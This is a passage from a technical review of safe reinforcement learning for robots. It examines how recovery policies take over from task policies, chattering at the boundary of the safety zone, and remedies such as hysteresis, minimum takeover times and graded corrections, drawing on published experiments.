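Some recovery policies choose the right direction but don't act forcefully enough. Ant's recovery policy was penalised in proportion to the square of its actions, which discouraged large torques. Daneshmand and colleagues think this is why it was less reliable than the other robots' recovery policies, since stabilising a four-legged body in three dimensions sometimes takes a strong correction. They haven't tested this by relaxing the penalty or training for longer. They deliberately kept the weak policy because recovery controllers on real robots will also have limits, such as motor strength.

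### Replaying the takeover with a stronger controller

A simulator makes it possible to tell a late takeover from a weak recovery:

1. Save the full state at each takeover that ended in a violation.
2. Restore each state and run the installed recovery policy several times, to check that the violation wasn't just bad luck.
3. From the same states, run a much stronger controller, such as a slow planner that uses the simulator itself to predict the results of its actions.
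4. If neither controller succeeds, go back a few steps and try again.

Suppose the braking car's installed recovery policy has learned to brake at only 2.5 m/s², while the stronger controller brakes at the car's full 5 m/s². The car starts at 10 m/s in both cases.

| Distance at takeover | Installed policy | Stronger controller | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | stops | stops | The takeover was early enough |
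| 12 m | hits at 6.3 m/s | stops | The recovery policy was too weak |
| 8 m | hits at 7.7 m/s | hits at 4.5 m/s | The takeover was too late for both |

When the takeover happens at 12 m, the designer can prevent the collision either by training the recovery policy to brake harder or by enlarging the zone so that the weak policy takes over at 20 m. By the definition of the recoverable set, 12 m is too late for the installed policy, although the car could still stop if it braked harder. At 8 m, only an earlier takeover will prevent the collision.

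The test is less conclusive when the stronger controller fails, because a planner may miss a manoeuvre that would have worked. Even when the planner succeeds, a learned policy may not be able to do the same, because the planner may use information that the robot's sensors don't provide or take more time than the robot has.

### States that another policy can recover

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Its benchmark contains 2,000 states in which a task has gone wrong, for example because the gripper has lost an object or approached it at a bad angle. Half come from RoboTwin and half from LIBERO, two sets of simulated manipulation tasks.

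To recreate a state, Li and colleagues reset the simulator and replay the recorded actions that led to it. They require the gripper and the objects to end up within 2 mm of their original positions, since a small difference can change whether a grasp succeeds. Each policy then takes over from the same state and tries to finish the original task.

All 200 RoboTwin test states come from failed runs of four policies. Li and colleagues let each policy try again from its own failures and compared it with five others.

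| Policy that got into trouble | States | Its own success rate | Best other policy | That policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 24 | 17.8% | SmolVLA | 58.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 37 | 19.8% | LingBot-VA | 70.3% |
| SmolVLA | 83 | 17.3% | Fast-WAM | 61.5% |
| π0.5 | 56 | 15.2% | X-VLA | 67.3% |

In every group, another policy succeeded at least three times as often as the one that had failed, so many of these states were recoverable, but not by the policy that had reached them. The policies can't simply be ranked from best to worst at recovery. SmolVLA recovered 58% of X-VLA's failures and X-VLA recovered 43% of SmolVLA's, yet each recovered less than a fifth of its own. The sets of states they can recover from seem to overlap only partly.

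Recovery also depends on the kind of trouble the robot is in, so an average catch rate can hide situations in which a recovery policy usually fails. LingBot-VA had the highest overall recovery rate on RoboTwin, 59.5%. It succeeded 86% of the time when the robot had to correct a bad pose while approaching an object, but only 22% of the time when the robot had to correct one while placing an object. Fast-WAM succeeded 65% of the time when correcting a bad pose during placement.

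Li and colleagues selected the states in a way that exaggerates the contrast. They chose points after which the original policy had failed for good, which puts that policy at a disadvantage. They also kept only states from which four screening policies had succeeded in 10 to 90% of 20 trials. This excludes states that no policy could recover from, so the results don't show what share of all failures a better policy could prevent. Success also means finishing the task, which can be harder or easier than avoiding a violation. A robot that drops a cup safely onto a cushion has failed the task, but one that knocks over a vase may still complete it.

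#### Earlier takeover or better control

Li and colleagues also tested both repairs on the LIBERO states, with π0.5 as the policy to be improved. Starting from the selected states, π0.5 finished the task 64.4% of the time. The rate rose to 74.0% when π0.5 started 30 steps earlier, before the error had fully developed, and to 71.2% when a separately trained correction policy acted for the first 30 steps from the selected states.

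The correction policy was trained on states from which π0.5 usually failed to recover but another policy usually succeeded. Its result shows that π0.5 lacked some skill that could be learned through training. The other result shows that π0.5 could have handled more of the failures if it had started sooner. Both problems can therefore affect the same set of failures, which would not be visible in a log that attributes each violation to either the critic or the recovery policy.

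Success at the ordinary task predicted recovery poorly. UnifoLM finished 98.8% of the LIBERO tasks from their normal starting states but only 48.0% from states where something had gone wrong. π0.5 finished slightly fewer from the normal states, 94.2%, but did much better when something had gone wrong. A designer who picks a recovery policy by its task performance may therefore pick the wrong one.

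### A weak recovery policy in a large zone

A larger recovery zone gives the recovery policy more chances both to prevent violations and to cause them. Daneshmand and colleagues tested this on Walker2D. They kept the trigger setting that had worked best, which was the one with the largest zone, and changed only the recovery policy. The three policies had catch rates of 97%, 72% and 58%.

| Catch rate | Falls in training | Average steps between falls | Task reward |
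|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9,634 | 830 | 636 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 67 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 69 | 30 |
| No recovery policy | 37,954 | 211 | 848 |

The two weaker policies, with catch rates of 72% and 58%, led to about three times as many falls as no recovery policy, and the walker learned almost nothing. Their results were statistically indistinguishable, so the harm didn't grow steadily as the catch rate fell. The recovery policy stopped being useful somewhere between 72% and 97%, but three candidates are too few to show where.

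A recovery policy with a catch rate of 72% could triple the number of falls, because one takeover is usually followed by others. The catch rate is measured in states where an unaided walker would nearly always have fallen, so even a poor recovery policy should improve the odds in any single takeover. But a successful recovery returns the walker to the task policy, under which it may lose its balance again at once. If each takeover has the same independent chance of success, a fall happens on average once every 33 takeovers at a catch rate of 97%, once every 3.6 at 72%, and once every 2.4 at 58%.

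Early in training, the recovery policy also takes over when the walker is not yet in trouble. The trigger radius starts at 0.05, or a tilt of about 6 degrees, and the recovery policy itself may cause falls that begin there. Because the walker never learned to walk with either weak policy, it probably kept falling about as often as an untrained walker throughout training, while the walker without a recovery policy improved.

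The size of the zone had opposite effects on the strong and weak policies. The trigger rarely fired in the earlier runs with the unscaled distance.

| Catch rate | Falls when the trigger rarely fired | Falls with the large zone |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 33,003 to 35,477 | 9,634 |
| 58% | 41,037 to 54,864 | 115,608 |

The large zone prevented most of the falls with the strong policy but at least doubled them with the weak one. Enlarging the zone after a series of violations is therefore risky unless someone has checked whether the recovery policy caused them.

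#### Screening before training

Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a recovery policy's catch rate before starting task training. As in their Walker2D tests, the recovery policy takes over from saved states in which the robot has just crossed the takeover boundary and would nearly always fall without help. The catch rate is the share of these states from which the recovery policy returns the robot to the region where the task policy is in control.

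On Walker2D, this measurement predicted which recovery policy would help during training, but the reward the policies earned in their own training did not. A sample of 200 states is easily enough to tell these policies apart, because the sampling error is about ±2 percentage points at a catch rate of 97% and about ±6 points at 72%. The evidence covers only one robot, so 97% isn't a general pass mark.

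The catch rate applies only to the boundary and the kind of states used in the test. On Ant, Daneshmand and colleagues recorded the state at every takeover in one training run of SafeExplorer and one of the variant that doesn't teach the task policy to copy successful recoveries. They then ran the same recovery policy from each state.

| Training method | Takeovers | Recoveries without a fall | Failed recoveries |
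|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeExplorer | 16,366 | 91.3% | about 1,400 |
| Without copying recoveries | 35,150 | 70.4% | about 10,400 |

The variant's task policy triggered more than twice as many takeovers, and in states that were harder to recover from. Its failed recoveries were part of a cycle of the robot returning to the same kind of trouble. On HalfCheetah and Go1, whose recovery policies were more reliable, the two training methods had almost the same success rates.

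Since the task policy changes which states the recovery policy has to handle, a screen that uses an untrained robot may become outdated during training. The replay results aren't comparable with the Walker2D catch rates, because the replay results include every takeover, even from states where the robot might have stayed up by itself.

### Training that widens the recoverable set

If the replay test shows that a stronger controller could have prevented the violation, the next step is to train a better recovery policy. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, did this for skidding cars. They first trained a policy to race in simulation, where it discovered drifting, which is cornering fast while the tyres slide. They then trained it further on a recovery task, in which the car must return to stable, straight driving without leaving a lane 2.2 m wide.

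Ilie and colleagues measured the recoverable set by starting each controller from the same 294 states. These states combined different speeds, directions and rates of spin with sideslip angles, the angle between where a car points and where it is going. Sideslip went up to about 80 degrees, although the recovery training had started from at most 20. They enlarged this range until every controller failed from the most extreme states, so the counts are useful for comparing controllers but don't show how often a car would recover on a real road.

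| Controller | States recovered, out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Stanley, a standard path-following controller | 38 |
| A planner with a simplified tyre model | 43 |
| Recovery training only | 94 |
| Recovery training from a wider range of states | 87 |
| Recovery training from a gradually widened range | 92 |
| Racing training only | 95 |
| Racing training, then recovery training | 109 |

Stanley is an example of a recovery controller with too few actions available. It only steers, and in these tests the car's target speed stayed at its initial value, so it couldn't brake or accelerate to regain control. The learned policies could control both steering and speed.

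The policy that learned racing first recovered from 15 more states than the one trained only on recovery. Two attempts to start recovery training from a wider range of skids did slightly worse than ordinary recovery training. This suggests that training a recovery policy on more of the states it will face doesn't necessarily improve it. Racing gave the policy practice at entering, holding and leaving a slide, and helped most where the car's spin was increasing its sideslip. The racing policy recovered from some of these states without recovery training. The policy trained on both had 120 million steps of racing before its 50 million steps of recovery training, so longer training may also explain part of its advantage.

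Replacing a recovery policy can create new failures even if the new policy recovers from more states overall. The combined policy recovered from 72 states that Stanley couldn't, but failed in one of the 38 states that Stanley recovered from. A new policy therefore needs to be tested on the states where the old one succeeded as well as those where it failed.

Ilie and colleagues also tested the combined method on a one-tenth-scale physical car. They matched the simulator to the car, retrained the policy, and made the car skid by replaying recorded commands. The same commands didn't always produce the same skid. In the easiest of three situations, the middle half of the runs began with spin rates between 14 and 100 degrees per second, so they repeated each situation 30 times with each controller (one run was lost to corrupted data).

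| Situation | Stanley | Racing, then recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 100% |
| Medium | 13% | 97% |
| Hard | 0% | 50% |

The largest gain was in the medium situation, where a takeover would have been too late for Stanley in most runs but was early enough for the learned policy in nearly all. The learned policy still failed half the time in the hard situation, so a recovery zone for this car would have to trigger the takeover before the skid became that severe.

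## Repeated switching near the zone boundary

A recovery policy can succeed at every takeover and still leave the agent stuck. In Recovery RL, the task policy regains control as soon as the estimated risk of its proposed action is ε or less. If nothing else has changed, it steers the agent straight back to where the recovery policy took over.

### The cycle on a line

Suppose a robot without momentum moves along a line in steps of 1 m. Its goal is at 9 m and a hazard begins at 10 m. The task policy always steps towards the goal, the recovery policy always steps back, and ε is 0.3. The robot could safely reach the goal, but the critic overestimates the risk near the hazard.

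| Step | Position | Proposed position | Critic's value | Acting policy | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m | 6 m | 0.12 | Task | 6 m |
| 2 | 6 m | 7 m | 0.21 | Task | 7 m |
| 3 | 7 m | 8 m | 0.34 | Recovery | 6 m |
| 4 | 6 m | 7 m | 0.21 | Task | 7 m |
| 5 | 7 m | 8 m | 0.34 | Recovery | 6 m |

From step 3 on, the robot alternates between 6 m and 7 m. The policy in control changes at every step, and the robot never reaches its goal unless training changes the critic or one of the policies. The braking car with the oversized zone also switched many times, but it arrived because the distance its critic required shrank as the car slowed, whereas the robot's zone boundary stays fixed.

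Control engineers call this repeated switching "chattering". *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) reports that a safety filter chattered in simulation even with a very accurate model of the machine. So a better critic might not end the switching if the task policy keeps steering the machine towards the boundary.

Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, report a more extreme loss of progress. They tested Recovery RL on a simulated arm that has to carry an object over a low wall. Without protection, the task policy succeeded in 90% of 150 episodes but hit the wall in 94%. With Recovery RL at ε = 0.5, the arm hit the wall in only 6% of episodes but never completed the task. At ε = 0.8, it completed the task in 92% of episodes but hit the wall in 97%. Chen and Nan attribute the failure at 0.5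 to recovery actions displacing all progress on the task. They didn't count switches between the two policies, so the arm may have switched back and forth or may have stayed under the recovery policy.

#### Moving along the boundary

Because the zone contains state-action pairs, a robot can still travel along its edge. Suppose the hazard is a long wall and the goal lies far along it. At 7 m from the wall, a step towards it scores 0.34, but a parallel step stays at 7 m and scores 0.21, so the task policy can keep taking parallel steps. A zone of states alone would block both steps if it included the 7 m line.

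The task policy has to propose the parallel step, though. If it proposes diagonal steps, 1 m towards the wall and 1 m along it, the recovery policy replaces every second one with a step back, so the robot zigzags along the wall at half the speed.

Chen and Nan's rule accounts for the direction of movement. Their system calculates how fast the robot is approaching the nearest obstacle and leaves the proposed action unchanged unless that speed exceeds a small threshold. For the arm, they used the commanded movement instead of the measured one, because an arm pressed against a wall has no speed even while its policy commands it to keep pushing. They also trained the arm's recovery policy to lift the arm slightly near the wall, since a purely horizontal retreat could leave it stalled in front of the obstacle.

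### Switching when the robot hardly moves

Control can also switch because the critic's output fluctuates around ε. Sensor noise and any random exploration in the proposed action change the critic's input, and updates during training change the critic itself.

If the robot stays nearly still and the critic's value has an independent, normally distributed error at each step, the decision differs between two consecutive steps with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the value exceeds ε.

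| Distance of the average value below ε | Chance of recovery acting | Changes of control per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 27 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2% | 4 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.3 |

With a standard deviation of 0.02 and ε = 0.3, an average value of 0.28 is close enough to ε to cause frequent switching. Errors that persist from one step to the next would cause fewer switches. *Eureka* (2026) describes the same problem in software that switches between a general and a specialised AI agent, where small estimation errors can flip the mode repeatedly if there is one shared threshold.

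To keep network updates from causing such flips, Chen and Nan used a separate copy of the critic to trigger recovery. They updated the copy only every 40,000 steps for the arm, and never during training in their maze tasks. The drawback is that errors in a frozen copy don't get corrected.

### How risk accumulates

Each return to the boundary may carry a small risk, for example because a wheel slips. If the chance of a violation is 1% per cycle and the cycles are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n cycles is

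1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 10% after 10 cycles, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. On the line, 100 cycles take only 200 steps.

The critic's discount hides most of this risk. If the violation can happen only at the end of each two-step cycle, an exact critic gives the cycle a value of

0.01γ² / (1 − 0.99γ²)

which is about 0.02 at γ = 0.8. That is far below an ε of 0.3, even though a robot that cycles forever is almost certain to have a violation eventually. A low score for each action therefore doesn't make it safe to repeat that action indefinitely.

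The 63% figure rests on the strong assumption that the cycles are independent. It applies when something new, such as a gust of wind or a patch of dust, affects each cycle. If the recovery always works from this state, a hundred repetitions add no risk. If a hidden fault such as a worn brake determines the outcome, it will show up in the first few cycles.

Rapid switching may also make each cycle riskier. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that a filter's safety guarantee depends on a model of the machine, and that engineers may not have tested this model with commands that change so rapidly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues note in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) that switching can destabilise a system even when both of its controllers are stable. For example, suppose each controller lets an error grow by 10% in the first tenth of a second after it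 takes over, and then steadily removes it. If control changes every tenth of a second, the error is more than ten times as large after 25 changes.

### Changes of control and the intervention rate

The intervention rate doesn't show how often control switches between the task policy and the recovery policy. If the recovery policy acts on 60 of an episode's 120 steps, it may have acted for 60 consecutive steps, which makes two switches if the task policy acts before and after. It may also have acted on every other step, which makes 119 switches.

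Repeated switching is different from swings in the intervention rate over training, which happen over many episodes as the critic and the policies learn. These swings can occur even if control changes only twice per episode. On the real robot, *SEVI* shows a falling rate for its own critic and larger swings for an ordinary one, with one training run each. It infers from the falling rate that repeated switching became less frequent, which is plausible, but it doesn't count the switches.

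The other studies of learned zones considered here also don't show how common the cycle is or how many violations it causes. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* reports that switching delays the agent on its way to goals, but doesn't give the number of switches. Chen and Nan publish counts of recovery triggers, but these appear to be counts of steps rather than switches, since the seven "takeovers" in one episode were a single interval of seven steps.

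### Separate thresholds for takeover and return

According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), the usual remedies for chattering are hysteresis, a minimum time between switches, or both. Hysteresis means using one threshold for takeover and a stricter one for return. Suppose the recovery policy on the line takes over when the proposed action scores above 0.3 but returns control only when it scores below 0.15. At 7 m the recovery policy takes over and steps back to 6 m. The next proposal scores 0.21, so the recovery policy keeps control and steps back to 5 m. There the proposal scores 0.12, so the task policy resumes.

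The cycle now takes four steps instead of two. If each approach to the boundary still carries a 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation over 200 steps falls from 63% to about 39%. But the recovery policy still acts on half the steps, and the robot still doesn't reach its goal.

Hysteresis works better against noise. If the critic's error never exceeds E in either direction and the gap between the thresholds is wider than 2E, noise alone can't make the value cross back and forth over both thresholds. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a hysteresis band guarantees a minimum time between switches when the score changes smoothly. Similarly, a score that changes by at most 0.05 per step takes at least three steps to cross a gap of 0.15. But if the critic's value jumps at the edge of the recoverable set, as the braking car's exact critic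 does, it may cross the whole gap in one step.

*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, uses regions instead of two critic values. It checks the robot's state at least once every Δ seconds and switches to the safe controller if the robot could leave its safe region within 2Δ. It returns control only after the robot has reached a smaller, "safer" region. In Chen and Nan's mazes, recovery can start when the robot is less than 0.25 from an obstacle, and the exit distance is 0.35. They also limit each recovery to 20 steps so that the robot can't stay in recovery indefinitely. They didn't test either setting separately.

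Hysteresis also needs tuning and may not remove all the chatter. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) used a smoothed form with three hand-tuned parameters, and the control input still chattered as the system approached the boundary.

#### A measured case with a human supervisor

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measured how much a similar rule reduces switching. In their system, a robot hands control to a supervisor when a learned classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's. An older method, SafeDAgger, returns control as soon as the classifier stops predicting too large a difference. LazyDAgger returns it only when the actual difference between the two actions falls below a stricter limit.

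In three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger made 46 to 79% fewer changes of control. Hoque and colleagues also ran ten trials of each rule on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with a person as the supervisor.

| Total over ten trials | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of control | 53 | 21 |
| Supervisor's actions | 34 | 43 |
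| Robot's actions | 108 | 47 |
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |

The supervisor took more actions, but in fewer and longer interventions. Hoque and colleagues measure the total burden as L × changes of control + supervisor's actions, where L is the burden of one change relative to one action. The two rules impose the same burden when 53L + 34 = 21L + 43, or L ≈ 0.28. When L is higher than that, LazyDAgger's rule imposes less.

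The improvement in success may not carry over to a recovery policy. Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures happened because the trial ran out of actions. A supervisor who keeps control for longer can finish a difficult fold, but a recovery policy would only retreat further. LazyDAgger also decides whether to return control by comparing the robot's action with the supervisor's true action, whereas a recovery system has only the critic's estimate.

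### Why equal thresholds were safest on the drone

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking over was the best compromise on the cart, but equal thresholds were safest on the drone. The researchers report much more instability when the drone's recovery policy took over above 20 predicted steps and returned control below 10. They don't measure the cause or say exactly what they mean by "instability".

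Even equal thresholds leave some hysteresis in this system, because the takeover test scores the recovery policy's action and the return test scores the task policy's. Suppose both thresholds are 10, and the predictions are 9 steps after the recovery policy's action and 13 after the task policy's. Whichever policy has control then keeps it, because 9 is below the takeover threshold and 13 is above the return threshold. The drone experiment therefore compared a narrower gap with a wider one and didn't test a system without hysteresis.

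The wider gap also combines two changes. The mixed setting delays the takeover compared with 10 for both thresholds, and that delay alone could cause more mistakes. Compared with 20 for both, it delays only the return. If it was worse than both equal settings, as the researchers' general conclusion suggests, the longer recoveries must have done some harm too.

One possible reason is that a longer retreat gives the drone a longer run-up to the boundary. If it accelerates steadily from rest, doubling the run-up doubles its braking distance, and an inaccurate critic might not take over early enough to allow for this. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the cart also has momentum and the wider gap helped it.

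The two machines' recovery policies also had different training goals. The cart's policy in the threshold tests had been trained both to return to a calm state and to stay away from the limits. The drone's policy had been trained only to return to a calm state, and the distance to the limits was used only in the switching rule. Keeping that policy in control for longer might therefore protect the drone less. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't repeat the threshold comparison with the other kind of recovery policy.

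Their analysis of a failed cart episode suggests another possible cause. The disagreement between the critics rose and fell as control switched between the policies, because the task policy moved towards states that the recovery policy had rarely visited in training. If the same happens on the drone, the risk estimate becomes less reliable each time the task policy regains control, just when it is needed to trigger the next takeover. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to record the number of switches, the length of each recovery and the speed at each takeover.

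### A minimum time under recovery

A designer can also require the recovery policy to keep control for a minimum number of steps. If the minimum is five, the robot on the line backs up from 7 m to 2 m and then takes five steps to return. It still makes no progress, but each cycle now takes ten steps, so the chance of a violation over 200 steps falls to about 18%, again assuming a 1% risk per approach.

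The minimum time in control should apply only to the recovery policy. If the task policy also had to keep control for several steps, the rule could delay an urgent takeover.

The traditional Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, more dependable backup. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain that once the backup takes over, it keeps control permanently, and they note that little work existed on switching back. This rules out repeated switching entirely, but the high-performance controller can no longer contribute to the task.

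Jäger and colleagues measured the downside of a long minimum takeover time. Their simulated delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of a planned path. A reinforcement learning controller can drive it at up to 1 m/s, and the backup follows the path at no more than 0.5 m/s. To choose the minimum time, they ran the backup from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. From states in its safe region, the backup took at most 12.45 seconds to settle on the path, so they made every takeover last at least that long.

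They then drove each controller 30 times around a track with sharp corners.

| Controller | Average speed | Greatest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Backup alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Both, with the minimum time | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |

The combined system stayed within the limit but was hardly faster than the backup alone. A takeover at a corner probably explains much of this. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6.2 m in 12.45 seconds, and the straight sections are only 7.5 or 10 m long. On a gently curved track, the combined system drove almost exactly as fast as the learned controller because it rarely needed the backup.

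Jäger and colleagues instead suggest a minimum average time between switches, which would allow some quick returns. They warn that this needs closer monitoring. Another option would be to estimate the settling time from the current state, since most recoveries should take less time than the worst case.

### Smaller corrections before a full takeover

A system that uses hysteresis or a minimum time still replaces the whole action. A graded system changes the action slightly when danger is moderate and replaces it fully only in emergencies.

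The simplest version mixes the two policies' actions, giving the recovery policy more weight as the robot approaches the boundary. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) does this with a performance controller and a safety controller. The system then approaches the switching surface gradually, so small numerical errors are less likely to push it across. Suppose that, on the line, the recovery policy's weight rises linearly from 0 at 5 m to 1 at 8 m. The forward and backward steps cancel at 6.5 m, so the robot settles there. It no longer chatters, but it is no closer to completing its task.

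#### Looking several steps ahead

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduce chattering by making the filter plan its corrections further ahead. An ordinary filter makes the smallest possible change to the next command, so it often waits until the machine is close to the boundary and then needs a large correction. Their version simulates the controller's next M commands and minimises

Σ 0.85ʲ × (size of the correction j steps ahead)²

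for j from 0 to M − 1. With M = 1, this is the ordinary filter. They tested both on a small real drone whose controller tried to fly past a position limit, with five flights per setting.

| Measure | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in commands | 30.3 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.42 m | 0.30 m |
| Steps with a correction, out of 497 | 76 | 175 | 194 |

With a horizon of M = 10, the drone's average swing near the boundary fell from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter intervened on 39% of the steps instead of 15%, although the corrections were smaller overall. Choosing a filter by its intervention rate alone would therefore have favored the one that chattered most. The longer horizon also took about 60% more computing time in simulation, and the method requires a model of the machine, which many systems with a learned zone don't have.

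#### Graded correction with a learned critic

Chen and Nan's system uses a critic to estimate the risk of a collision and a penalty for getting too close to obstacles, without simulating future steps. The system looks for a better action if the collision risk is high, if a moderate risk coincides with a high penalty, or if the critic's two networks give very different estimates of the risk. It samples actions near the proposed one and refines the best with a few gradient steps. It executes the new action only if that lowers the estimated collision risk by a minimum amount. The recovery policy takes over when the robot is very close to an obstacle, is moving towards it and has a high estimated collision risk.

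On the wall task, they compared the full system with a version that could only use full recovery.

| Measure | Recovery only | Small corrections and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Share of steps in collision | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Episodes without a collision, out of 150 | 108 | 130 |
| Recovery triggers per episode | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Small corrections per episode | 0 | 15.8 |

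The small corrections reduced the need for recovery by 14%, but total interventions rose from 12.6 to 26.6 per episode. The corrections also added computation, and Chen and Nan identify the search for a better action as the main obstacle to real-time use. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference in collisions could be due to chance.

In the maze experiments, which used three training runs, combining small corrections with recovery also led to fewer collisions than using either alone. In the larger maze, 40% of episodes had a collision with the full system, compared with 46% with small corrections only and 51% with recovery only. Task success stayed at about 80% in all three versions. Graded correction therefore made the robots safer without lowering task success. Without a count of control changes, though, we can't tell whether less switching made them safer.

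## How zone errors affect what the policies learn

Each takeover changes the training data as well as the robot's path. The agent records the result of the recovery policy's action but never observes what the task policy's action would have done. A zone in the wrong place therefore gives both the critic and the task policy misleading examples, and the next version of the zone depends on what they learn from those examples.

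### How the zone shapes the critic's data

Takeovers keep the critic from getting new data on harmless actions inside an oversized zone, but offline data can sometimes help lower its risk estimates. Recovery RL keeps the offline transitions in the critic's training data and recomputes a transition's target each time it is reused, based on the composite policy's current choice of next action. If an old transition leads into the zone and the critic now assigns a low risk to the recovery policy's next action, the estimated risk of moving into the zone falls. This can't help where there are no offline transitions.

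Successful recoveries make the zone smaller. Suppose the braking car's critic is first trained on records of cars that drove into the obstacle without braking, with γ at 0.95 and ε at 0.3. Holding 10 m/s then scores 0.95ᵏ when the collision is k steps ahead, so the recovery policy takes over 23 m from the obstacle, and it stops the car every time. Learning from these successes, the critic lowers the scores of the actions that led to the takeovers, and the takeover point moves closer to the obstacle. It ends up between 11 m and 10 m, where it would be with an exact critic. The distance left when the car stops falls from 13 m to less than 1 m.

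This follows from the training rule, but Thananjeyan and colleagues don't report how the boundary moved during training. In Object Extraction, Recovery RL did somewhat worse without online updates, so the updates helped there on balance. The falling intervention rate in *SEVI* is consistent with a shrinking zone, but a task policy that had learned to avoid risky states would produce the same curve.

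A long safe period also makes violations rarer in the training data. In Object Extraction, 80,000 steps without a violation would cut the number of transitions with violating states in a training batch from about 18 to about 4. By then, the replay buffer, which stores the past transitions used to make up batches, would have reached its limit of 100,000. If it discards the oldest transitions first, as such buffers usually do, it would start to lose the offline violations, and the critic could become less accurate about hazards that the recovery policy had kept the agent away from.

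### Credit for a replaced action

When the recovery policy takes over, Recovery RL stores the task policy's proposed action with the outcome of the recovery policy's action. This practice, called relabelling, misstates which action the robot took, but it correctly describes the environment the task policy acts in, where proposing that action leads to that outcome.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. The task policy expects the direct route to take 4 more steps, for a value of −3.4, but an obstacle blocks it. A detour takes 12 steps, for a value of −7.2. Whenever the task policy proposes a step forward, the recovery policy moves the robot back.

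With relabelling, the task policy learns that proposing the forward step takes two steps, one back and one to return, and leaves the robot where it was. That makes the proposal worth −7.7 at best, so the detour becomes the better choice. If the system stored the executed action instead, the task policy would learn what stepping back does, but its estimate for stepping forward would stay near −3.4, so it would keep proposing that step.

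Recovery RL rarely completed the Object Extraction task when Thananjeyan and colleagues left out the relabelling. They tested this in only one domain, but the robot there often has to work close to the blocks, where takeovers are likely.

Relabelled records can become outdated. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning, so a proposal that triggers a takeover now may not trigger one later. If the zone once closed off a passage and has since shrunk, the replay buffer still contains transitions in which entering the passage sent the robot back. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the task policy's environment can change even within an episode. They assume that these changes stop after pretraining when they argue that the task policy should improve as it would in an ordinary environment.

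#### A value of zero for rejected actions

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli object that relabelling doesn't stop the task policy from proposing unsafe actions. They are most concerned about early training, when the system may wrongly allow an unsafe action that earns a high reward. The task policy can then get stuck proposing it. Their rule for the task policy's values is

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)] if the system allows action a in state s

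Q(s, a) = 0 if the system rejects it

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is the reward discount. Each takeover leads to two updates. The system assigns zero to the proposed action, then learns from the backup policy's action, which is the one it executed.

Giving rejected actions a value of zero discourages the task policy from choosing them only if rewards are never negative, as Goodall and Belardinelli assume. In the detour example, zero would be the highest value available, so the task policy would prefer rejected actions. One of their test environments has average returns of about −21 per episode, so it violates this assumption unless they shifted the rewards for training.

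In environments small enough to store every value in a table, the task policy's values provably converge to those of the best policy restricted to allowed actions. Wrongly rejecting an action can still delay this convergence for a long time. The action's value stays at zero until the system allows it, and even then the task policy has to try it despite that value.

Their guarantee for the version that learns a model of the environment also requires many visits to every state-action pair, in proportion to

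(H/ε′)² × S × log(AS/δ)

where H is the number of steps within which danger must show up, ε′ is the tolerated error in the risk, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance that the check fails. With H = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, the first factor alone is a million. The requirement includes pairs that the system would block, so the proof doesn't remove the need for evidence from inside the zone.

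In the small environments used to test it, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, while Recovery RL and the other methods were less consistent. RECREG also uses a different critic from Recovery RL, so the comparison doesn't show how much the zero-value rule contributed.

### Why on-policy methods need a different rule

Recovery RL trains its task policy with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. SafeExplorer builds on PPO, an on-policy algorithm that learns from actions its current policy has just sampled. PPO makes an action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

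Daneshmand and colleagues argue that relabelling biases this kind of update. If the task policy proposes a reckless action and the recovery policy saves the robot, PPO may make the reckless action more likely, even though the robot never executed it.

This may not be a bias in the strict sense. SafeExplorer's trigger depends only on the state, so once the robot is outside the safe region, the task policy's proposal doesn't affect the outcome. Over many proposals from the same state, the undeserved credit and blame would cancel out, leaving only noise. In practice, PPO uses a limited batch, reuses it ten times and caps large changes, so the cancellation is incomplete. If the system stores the recovery policy's action as if the task policy had chosen it, the errors don't cancel even in theory.

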